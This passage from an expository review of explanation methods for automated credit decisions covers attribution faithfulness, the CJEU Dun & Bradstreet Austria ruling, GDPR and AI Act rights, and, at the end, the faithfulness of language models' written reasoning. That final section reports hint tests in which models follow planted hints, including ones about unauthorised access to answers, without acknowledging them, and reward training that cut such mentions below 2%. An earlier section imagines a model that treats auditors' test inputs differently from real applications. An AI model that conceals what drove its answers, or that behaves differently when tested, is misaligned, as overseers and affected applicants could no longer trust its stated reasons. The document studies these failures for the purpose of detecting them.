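They conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of reasons doesn't make one. If a notice gives "income" as the reason, the applicant could take it to mean that her low income was enough for a refusal, which is true in the two-factor example, or that the refusal depended on her income, which is false. On this view, which reading matters depends on what the explanation is for. US law probably settles this case, since a notice must include every principal reason and her credit history counted exactly as much as her income.

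Other researchers blame the measures. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who concluded that some of them "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and Azzolin and colleagues, who doubted that faithfulness is a sensible goal for one type of neural network. Shanklin and colleagues reply that a reliability test shows how consistently a measure captures something, but not whether it was the right thing to measure. This is fair, but both views could be correct, because a measure can have a clear purpose and still serve it badly. The framework also admits only measures that judge an explanation by the model's output scores, so, as expected, they share a standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks that an explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject that standard.

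One reason to distrust the measures is that they rely on artificial inputs. If an analyst deletes half the words in a sentence, the output may change because the remainder is unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a set of changes within a stated tolerance and the developer trained the model to handle inputs changed in that way. A developer can meet the second condition by hiding parts of the input during training, which an outside auditor who receives a finished model can't do.

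Some attributions do well despite these problems. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports tests on 30 series of sales data. Hiding the inputs in order of their attributed importance reduced the forecast's accuracy far faster than hiding them in random order, and restoring them in order of importance also recovered it faster. This is good evidence that the attributions carried information about the model, though a random order is a weak baseline.

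A harder test compares attributions with the measured effect of changing each feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) ran this test on 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP's ranking of the features by importance correlated only weakly with the measured effects (0.26 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement). It had no reliable correlation with the direction of the effects. Getting the direction wrong would be serious in a notice explaining a loan refusal, because the lender could list a factor that had counted in the applicant's favour.

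### Randomisation tests

A more basic test is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a neural network's output. They replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards, and compared the highlighted images before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A method that highlights the same pixels for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels cannot be explaining what the correctly trained network learned.

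The plain gradient, which shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output, passed the test, and so did GradCAM. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their images stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several parts of the network, but the correlation between the old and new attributions fell to about zero when they took plus and minus signs into account. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced images strikingly similar to those from some of the methods. Someone judging by eye could therefore accept an explanation that had nothing to do with the network.

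Later researchers kept the principle behind the test but questioned its results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Its experiments used specially made images in which only one part was relevant to what the network had learned to recognise, so the researchers knew roughly where the highlights should fall. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model's parameters. Failing the test is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but it does not prove the method useless. Passing proves even less, because an explanation that changes whenever the model changes can still be wrong every time.

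### When explanation methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had often encountered such disagreements. One had seen two methods disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan refusal.

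The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of top reasons that two explanations have in common:

agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) ÷ k

If two tools each give four reasons for a refusal and have two in common, their agreement is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, and switching tools would change half of the reasons in the notice. The six methods often disagreed. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

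Researchers have found several causes of disagreement between attribution methods, and not all of them mean that an explanation is wrong. Often the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to five choices that users rarely see, including the comparison case and what it means to remove an input. For example, one analyst calculating Shapley values might replace an applicant's income with incomes from the comparison cases, regardless of her other details. Another might use only incomes typical of people who share those details. Their results can differ whenever the inputs are related, even if both calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

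Random variation is another cause of disagreement between tools. In tests reported in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. An analyst should therefore measure how much each tool's results vary for the same case before comparing the two tools.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This might spare a lender from choosing between conflicting notices, but agreement is poor evidence that explanations are faithful when the model was trained to produce it. Agreement can also be weak evidence without such training. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows mathematically that the conditions researchers usually impose on attribution methods tend to produce similar attributions, so two methods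 that meet the same conditions may agree for that reason alone.

Explanations can also change when a developer retrains the model. *Signal or noise?* compared neural networks that classify heart traces and differ only in the random numbers used in training. All performed well, but the average correlation between their attributions was only 0.52.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that some instability is unavoidable when inputs are correlated. In lending data, for example, income and the ratio of debt to income are usually correlated. Training twice might produce two equally accurate models, one relying mainly on income and the other on the ratio. A ranking of the two inputs must then change between the models, declare a tie, or be wrong about one of them. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.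 They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties.

The average would help someone study which factors generally matter. It is less suitable for an adverse action notice, which has to describe the decision of the one model the lender used. If that model relied on income, an average that ranked income and the debt ratio equally would be stable but inaccurate. The instability is a better reason to question the lender's choice of model, since an equally accurate model might have treated the applicant differently.

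### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that attributions from complete and linear methods cannot answer every question about a model's behaviour, even for a single fixed model. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for the comparison cases. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

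The theorem assumes that the developer uses a type of model flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off, as neural networks can. It also assumes that some of the comparison cases lie outside the applicant's immediate neighbourhood. Under these assumptions, an analyst who uses the attributions to infer how the model behaves near the applicant can, in the worst case, do no better than guessing at random.

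A model with income as its only input shows why. The table gives the scores from two such models. A higher score is better for the applicant.

| Model | Score at £30,000 | Score at £31,000 | Score at £60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 41 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 39 | 70 |

The applicant earns £30,000 and the comparison case earns £60,000. Completeness requires an attribution of 40 − 70 = −30 to income in both models. Earning another £1,000 would help her under model A and hurt her under model B, but nobody could tell from the attribution whether it would help or hurt. Adding more inputs doesn't remove the problem, because A or B could be one part of a larger model, and linearity would carry the same attribution over.

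Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a better decision, and to finding out whether a model relies on something it should ignore. Slightly changing an input with a large attribution may leave the output unchanged, and a model may still rely on an input whose attribution is zero.

The theorem still allows some ways to learn how a model responds to a change in its input. In a linear model, an extra £1,000 has the same effect at every income, so an attribution reveals the direction of the effect. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. Most simply, an analyst who wants to know what would happen at an income of £31,000 can run the model with that figure. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, and find that running the model repeatedly can then answer it better than many complex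 attribution methods.

The theorem is also about the worst case, so it does not show how often SHAP misleads people about real credit models. Wells Fargo's researchers want lenders to use models in which some factors can only count in one direction. Such a rule for income would forbid model B, but it would still allow a model whose score stays at 40 between £30,000 and £31,000. The applicant therefore could not rely on the attribution to work out whether a small rise in income would help.

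Some later writers misdescribe the result. Caraker and colleagues summarise it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both properties.

### The computing cost of exact attributions

Many lenders could not calculate exact Shapley values even after deciding what to measure. The calculation requires the model's score for every combination of the applicant's values and the comparison case's values. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each additional input doubles the number of scores required.

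| Inputs | Combinations | Example from the credit studies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | Wells Fargo's groups of factors |
| 10 | 1,024 | Wells Fargo's separate factors |
| 44 | About 17.6 trillion | FinRegLab's simpler models |
| 652 | A number with 197 digits | FinRegLab's complex models |

At a million runs a second, one explanation would take nearly seven months with 44 inputs and would be impossible with 652. Comparing the applicant with an average over 100 people instead of one comparison case could multiply the work by 100.

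Exact Shapley values take less computation for models built from decision trees. Each path through a tree tests only some of the inputs, so a program can work through the paths instead of the combinations of inputs. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* describes using one such program, Interventional Tree Explainer, to get exact Shapley values for complex tree models. The same approach would work for FinRegLab's XGBoost model, but not for its neural networks.

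For other models, analysts usually estimate the values from a sample of combinations. KernelSHAP, a common tool, fits a weighted linear formula to the sampled results. More samples give a better estimate but take longer. If the fourth and fifth reasons for a refusal have nearly equal values, sampling error alone could determine which one appears on the notice. LIME also relies on sampling. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that it was less stable than SHAP and needed more computation than the versions of SHAP made for particular types of model.

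Another way to save time is to train a second neural network to predict the Shapley values. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes one such tool, FastSHAP, which is fast enough for developers to use while training the main model. But the second network can make errors, so someone has to check its predictions against values calculated by a slower method.

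### Whether later explanations can certify fairness

Popoola and Sheppard also argue that post hoc explanations cannot certify that a model treats people by a fair procedure. They imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for a protected characteristic, such as race. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other, so comparing outcomes would not reveal the unequal treatment.

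Their proof covers explanation methods that can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Someone could build a model that treats groups alike on the inputs an auditor submits and differently on real applications, and the auditor would get the same explanations as for a fair model. The NIST report described earlier raised the same possibility for tools such as LIME. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying a fair procedure, and that better algorithms will not change this.

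The conclusion follows from an assumption about access that a regulator need not accept. A regulator could demand the program and the training records, or test the model on real past applications so that the test inputs would not look unusual. These measures would make deception much harder, though a person still could not read a large neural network and confirm that it was fair. Attributions can still help detect unfairness. If one shows that postcodes account for most refusals, investigators have something to pursue, although a clean result would do little to show that the model is fair.

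Popoola and Sheppard prefer to build fairness constraints into training or to use readable models such as scorecards. They have an interest in this conclusion because they developed some of the training methods and measures they survey, but the argument about access does not depend on those methods.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) makes a related objection about appeals, arguing that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the reasoning behind the decision. This objection is strong against LIME, which fits a separate, simpler model. It is too sweeping for exact Shapley values, which are calculated directly from the original model's scores, though they depend on the chosen comparison.

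Leonelli proposes instead that experts write down the relevant factors and their probable connections in advance, in a diagram called a Bayesian network. In a decision about welfare benefits, a language model would turn the applicant's documents into values for factors such as income and residency, and the network would do the reasoning, so the applicant could challenge a particular step. But the language model might misread the documents, and Leonelli accepts that translating ordinary language into the network's fixed categories is an unsolved problem.

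### Whether a faithful explanation shows how the world works

Scientists also use attributions to learn about the things their models predict, such as diseases. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that this inference fails even when the predictions are perfect and the explanations are perfectly faithful. Accurate predictions show that the model's outputs match what happens, and a faithful explanation shows how the model reaches those outputs, but the world may produce the outcome in a different way.

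Suppose a model predicts illness from body temperature. Warm rooms raise the thermometer's readings, and the model corrects for this by subtracting an amount that depends on room temperature. A faithful attribution would give room temperature some importance, even if it had no connection with who was ill. Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) report in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that many popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, give importance to suppressor variables. They treat this as a defect, and it is one for a doctor who wants to know what is associated with the illness. But a developer who wants to know what the model uses would be misled by an attribution that left room temperature out.

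Oh and Jin consider a reply from reliabilists, philosophers who hold that a belief can be justified if it comes from a reliable process. On this view, a model with a good enough record can justify some beliefs about the world even if it doesn't share the world's structure. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions, so a doctor may reasonably believe a reliable model's forecast without knowing why it is right. But they don't accept it for beliefs about causes, because two models with equally good records could rely on different factors.

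They accept a weaker use of attributions, as a source of hypotheses for scientists to investigate. Even then, they say, scientists need something from outside the model to justify taking a hypothesis seriously, such as an established theory, similar evidence from a system they already understand, or an experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong.

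## A refused phone contract in Austria

Judges have to decide whether a company has properly explained a decision, even though researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation of how the agency reached its result.

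CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Article 15(1)(h) gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars had long disagreed about what this meant. According to Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, some read it as a right to the reasons for an individual decision, while others thought companies only had to describe in general how their systems worked.

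### Years of litigation

CK first complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its assessment. The agency appealed, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not help her understand her score.

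That ruling became final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing new. She then sued the city, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

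The expert also wanted CK to receive other people's results, so that she could check whether the formula produced them. Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General advising the CJEU, specifies at least 25 comparable cases in his opinion, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. There was good reason to check, because the information the agency had sent CK showed a very good credit rating, while the profile behind the refusal classed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

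The Vienna court referred its questions to the CJEU in February 2022. The CJEU paused the case until it had decided one about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled in that case that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which another company "draws strongly" in deciding whether to offer a contract. Without that ruling, the agency could have said the phone company made the decision, and the phone company could have said it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

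### What the Court requires

The CJEU held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to someone's personal data to reach a particular result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and it must let the person understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must be able to understand how the company used it.

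A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough on its own, because most people could not use either. The complexity of a company's system also does not excuse it from the duty. The Court suggested that a counterfactual, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, might be sufficiently transparent and intelligible. It left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough for CK.

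The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the legal test, as in the American rules on adverse action notices. If the agency had calculated one score for CK and another for the phone company, it would have to explain the difference. The CJEU's Advocate General, Richard de la Tour, also wanted the information to be complete enough for the person to verify that the stated method had led to the decision, but the Court's answer does not include this condition. CK therefore has a right to a true explanation, but it is unclear whether that right includes the information needed to check it.

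### A sample explanation

Suppose that Marta, an invented applicant, also wants a phone contract. The credit agency gives everyone 40 points, adds two for each year at their current address, up to a maximum of 20, and takes off 15 for each unpaid debt that a debt collector has reported in the past three years. The phone company accepts people with at least 35 points. Marta has lived at her address for two years and has one reported debt, so she scores 40 + 4 − 15 = 29. The agency could write to her as follows:

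> We calculated your score from two facts: you have lived at your address for two years, and a debt collector reported an unpaid bill of €85 in your name last March. Each year at the same address raises the score, and an unpaid debt lowers it by much more. You scored 29, and the phone company accepts customers who score 35 or more. Without the debt, you would have scored 44. With five years at your address, you would have scored 35. If either fact is wrong, please tell us and we will correct it. You can also ask for a member of staff to review the refusal.

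The letter lists the data used and how each fact affected the result. It is short, leaves out the formula and includes two counterfactuals, so it would probably satisfy the Court if it is accurate. Marta can check both facts but not the agency's method. If the agency had also scored her postcode without saying so, the letter would be just as clear but would not describe the principles actually applied.

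A shorter letter might say only that Marta would have got the contract without the debt. The Court's remark about counterfactuals gives some support for this, but the letter would leave out the agency's use of her address history, so it might not meet the requirement that she be able to understand which of her data the agency used. A letter saying that the agency had given her address and payment history "equal weighting" would fail more clearly, since CK received much the same answer.

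### Choosing a counterfactual

The CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, considers counterfactuals a good way to comply. It cites *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018), which proposed them as a way to explain a decision without describing the model's workings. An analyst searches for an altered application x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

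λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term is the squared difference between these two scores, and the analyst raises its weight, λ, until they are close enough. The second term, d, measures how much the application has changed. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each fact by how much that fact typically varies between people, so that one year and one euro do not count as equal changes.

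Suppose that time at an address typically varies by six years and the number of debts by half a debt. For Marta, three more years at her address would be a change of 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, while removing the debt would be a change of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The search would choose the address, which also brings her to exactly 35 points. But she can only wait for the years to pass, whereas the debt might be a mistake that she could correct this week. The smallest change is not always the most useful one to report, and a company that wanted to discourage complaints could choose a counterfactual that gave the applicant nothing to dispute.

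Counterfactuals can also mislead people who act on them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) points out that one change in a person's life can alter several numbers in an application. Someone who moves to a better-paid job, for example, raises her income but resets her length of employment. The company may also have changed its model by the time she reapplies.

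### How authorities and courts have applied the judgment

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade body that represents credit agencies. The authority advised that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and that the explanation must deal with the individual's own case. It warned that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

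The authority then applied the judgment to the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. A customer had applied for electricity and gas through an agent in October 2023. Within a minute, the supplier sent a message welcoming the new customer and another refusing the contract because of poor creditworthiness. The supplier received up to 10,000 applications a month and said staff could not assess them all. KSV1870 argued that it only supplied information and that its calculation method was a trade secret.

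In its decision, which datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* dates to September 2025, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that KSV1870 had made an unlawful automated decision. It rejected the same complaint against the supplier, but ordered both companies to explain themselves within four weeks. The explanation had to:

- identify the personal data used and the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score;
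- show how important each input was and how it influenced the result;
- describe how the score could affect the customer's chances of getting or keeping a contract;
- be easy for an average person to find and understand.

The second requirement goes beyond the CJEU's wording and seems to call for something like an attribution. The order does not specify a method or a comparison case, so two agencies with identical models could give the same customer different figures and both claim to comply.

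In Germany, the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 for failing to properly explain its automated refusals of credit cards. German courts have disagreed about how readily to treat a score as a decision. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the LG Bayreuth presumed that a business that pays for scores relies heavily on them, unless someone proves otherwise. In *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025), the OLG München expected people who want to stop an agency from scoring them to prove their case individually. A lower court, LG München II (2025), held that an agency does not have to explain its scoring logic if there was no automated decision under Article 22.

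Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has taken a similar view. A man had asked a credit agency for his data in April 2021, two years after a mail-order company looked up his score. A lower court ordered an explanation because the score could have led to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that order because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually made such a decision about him.

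This limits the right to people who can identify a particular decision that affected them. Someone who sees only certain payment options on a website may not know that a company has refused her the others, so she may struggle to prove that there was a decision to explain. CK did not have this problem, because the operator had told her why it refused the contract.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general rule, because a data protection authority or court must weigh the competing interests in each case. A company that wants to keep part of an explanation secret must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but the person should still learn something. The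 same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's comparison cases would have done.

This procedure also lets officials who hold the formula and the applicant's data check whether an explanation is true by recalculating the score, which the applicant usually cannot do. But the officials need the necessary expertise, and the applicant has to trust their conclusion without seeing the evidence. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data, and calls the ruling a first step.

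Companies do have some reason to worry about what explanations reveal. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019) that someone who receives gradients as explanations can copy a model with far fewer queries than someone who sees only its predictions. For a purely linear model, a single gradient reveals the weight of every input. Counterfactuals also reveal information, because each one is a point close to the line between acceptance and refusal. For a linear model with n inputs, n suitably varied points exactly on that line are enough to locate it.

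Explanations can also reveal information about the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that some gradient-based explanations helped an outsider infer whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Methods that test altered copies of the input, as LIME does, leaked less. Explanations that cite similar past cases may show one customer's record to another.

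This evidence supports limits on the number and precision of explanations more than it supports secrecy. The researchers generally assumed an attacker who could request many explanations, often for inputs of the attacker's choice. Marta gets one letter about her own data, with rounded figures, which is far too little to reconstruct a complex model with many inputs. An agency could reasonably refuse to answer thousands of invented applications, or to provide exact gradients. Customers could learn more by pooling their letters, but a court can consider that risk when it decides how much detail to release.

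### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. The table compares this right with the one CK used.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
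|---|---|---|
| Technology | Any automated processing of personal data | High-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure |
| Human involvement | The decision must be solely automated, though a score can count as one | A person may make the final decision |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
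| Who explains | Whoever controls the data processing, such as a credit agency | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system and makes the decision |
| What they explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The main advantage of Article 86 is that a company cannot avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. But it covers only AI, and the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only follow rules written by people, so Marta's agency might be exempt. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it fills gaps in the GDPR without replacing it. CDBF expects that the CJEU's judgment could help courts interpret Article 86.

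Article 86 might still not cover a case like CK's. It concerns a decision that the deployer makes using the system's output. If a credit agency runs the system and a phone company makes the decision, the phone company could argue that it only bought a score and never used the AI system. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the GDPR with its SCHUFA ruling, but no equivalent ruling exists for the AI Act.

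It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade body, reports in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission had proposed delaying the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk and sets out the duties attached to them. Article 86 is in a later chapter on remedies, which was due to apply from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable.

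A refused applicant could therefore argue that the right already exists. The company could reply that Article 86 does not yet cover any system, because none legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The company's argument seems stronger, because the right depends on that classification. Even after December 2027, a transitional rule may exempt systems that were already in use, unless their designs have changed significantly. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for an applicant's claim.

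### Whether people can use explanations

The CJEU wants explanations that help people contest decisions, but researchers rarely test whether explanations help anyone. Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). Only 128 (0.7%) reported a study with human participants. The researchers narrowed the search with keywords, so they may have missed some studies, and not every paper in the field needs a human study. But they would have to have missed more than a thousand for the share to be close to 10%.

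*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, which state the cause of a decision. In the experiment, 127 people predicted the decisions of a simple system that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. People who saw counterfactuals predicted more accurately than those who saw no explanation, but no more accurately than those who saw causal explanations. They nevertheless found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. A company that tested its letters only by asking customers whether they liked them could therefore choose a format that teaches customers no more than the alternative.

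The participants also understood explanations about categories more easily than those about quantities. This suggests that Marta would find "without the debt" easier to use than "with five years at your address". However, the task was about alcohol limits, so it is only indirect evidence about credit.

Most evidence about contesting decisions concerns how fair people think the process is. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) presented 267 people with a loan scenario that varied in whether it included an explanation, human oversight and a way to appeal. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. The participants were not appealing against real refusals, so the experiment does not show whether explanations help people win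 appeals. In the KSV1870 case, the agency reviewed and improved the customer's score after the customer threatened to sue over incorrect data, well before the authority ordered a proper explanation. By the time the energy supplier offered other terms, the customer had already signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

An appeal often depends on an employee who reviews the system's decision, and explanations can make reviewers too trusting of the system. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but no more accurate than seeing only the advice and the system's confidence in it.

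The effect depends on how hard the advice is to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, mostly using mazes, for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Explanations reduced over-reliance when a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the system's answer easy to check. A reviewer could easily check Marta's letter against a record of the debt, but would find little to check in a list of 40 attributions from a neural network.

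Requiring reviewers to think first can also help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested 199 people on choosing healthier ingredients for meals with AI advice. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, ask to see it, or wait for it to appear. They followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately received the advice with an explanation, but they liked these procedures less.

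## Language models' written reasoning as an explanation

An analyst usually has to run a model many more times to produce an attribution or a counterfactual. Many large language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, sometimes at great length, which seems to offer an explanation with much less computation. If Alice's bank used such a model to assess loans, the text might include her income of £30,000, her missed payment and the conclusion that the bank should refuse her. The model would produce this text on the way to its recommendation, so the bank would not need to run it again, and Alice could read the text without any training in statistics.

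But she could read it only if the bank and the model's developer let her. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a test of six models on 100 prompts meant to draw out their reasoning. GPT-5 gave the answer but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of the prompts, and none of the other five models did this. The researchers defined this kind of refusal after reading GPT-5's responses, which partly explains why the count is so high, but blind judges still found the pattern only in GPT-5.

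Visible reasoning can still fail as an explanation in two ways. It can leave out a factor that affected the decision, such as Alice's postcode. It can also describe a method the model did not use, such as when a model gives a wrong account of how it added two numbers. The bank's model might refuse Alice because her application resembled others the bank had refused, then write as though it had worked through a scorecard. An American lender that copied either kind of reasoning into an adverse action notice could break the rule requiring accurate reasons.

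### The hint test

Nobody holds a separate record of why a language model gave an answer, so researchers plant a reason themselves and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, say C. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
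3. Keep the case only if the model now answers C. The hint has then apparently changed the answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a single rate:

faithfulness rate = (kept cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all kept cases)

Other hints tell the model that it chose C in an earlier conversation, put C in what looks like the question's answer key, or say that the automatic grader will mark C as correct. Another says that C comes from unauthorised access to the answers.

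The test detects omissions much better than it detects invented methods. A model's written reasoning could mention the professor and still misdescribe everything else the model did. The test also counts some accurate reasoning as a failure. A model that sometimes answers B and sometimes C might switch for reasons unrelated to the hint, and reasoning that omits the hint would then be correct.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

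Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. As Young recounts, they added biasing features to their prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The models' answers changed systematically, but their written reasoning did not mention the biasing features.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases kept for analysis and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. When further training led a model to rely on hints more often to earn its reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

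Young ran the test on 12 models with open weights in February and March 2026, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these, or 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not strongly related to model size.

These figures are much higher than Anthropic's, but they do not show that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the difference could come from his more explicit hints, his broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible changes to the model since the earlier test.

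The models' reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of the hints about unauthorised access but only 53.9% of those about the professor and 35.5% of those about an earlier conversation. This difference is worrying for decisions like Alice's, because her file is unlikely to contain a stolen answer key but might well contain a loan officer's note recommending refusal or a record of an earlier refusal.

Customers would probably learn of a hint's influence less often than these rates suggest, because a company might show them only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. The reverse happened in only 0.5% of cases, and in 11.8% the model mentioned the hint in neither. If a bank kept the reasoning private and sent Alice only the final answer, it would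 usually be sending her the less faithful of the two texts.

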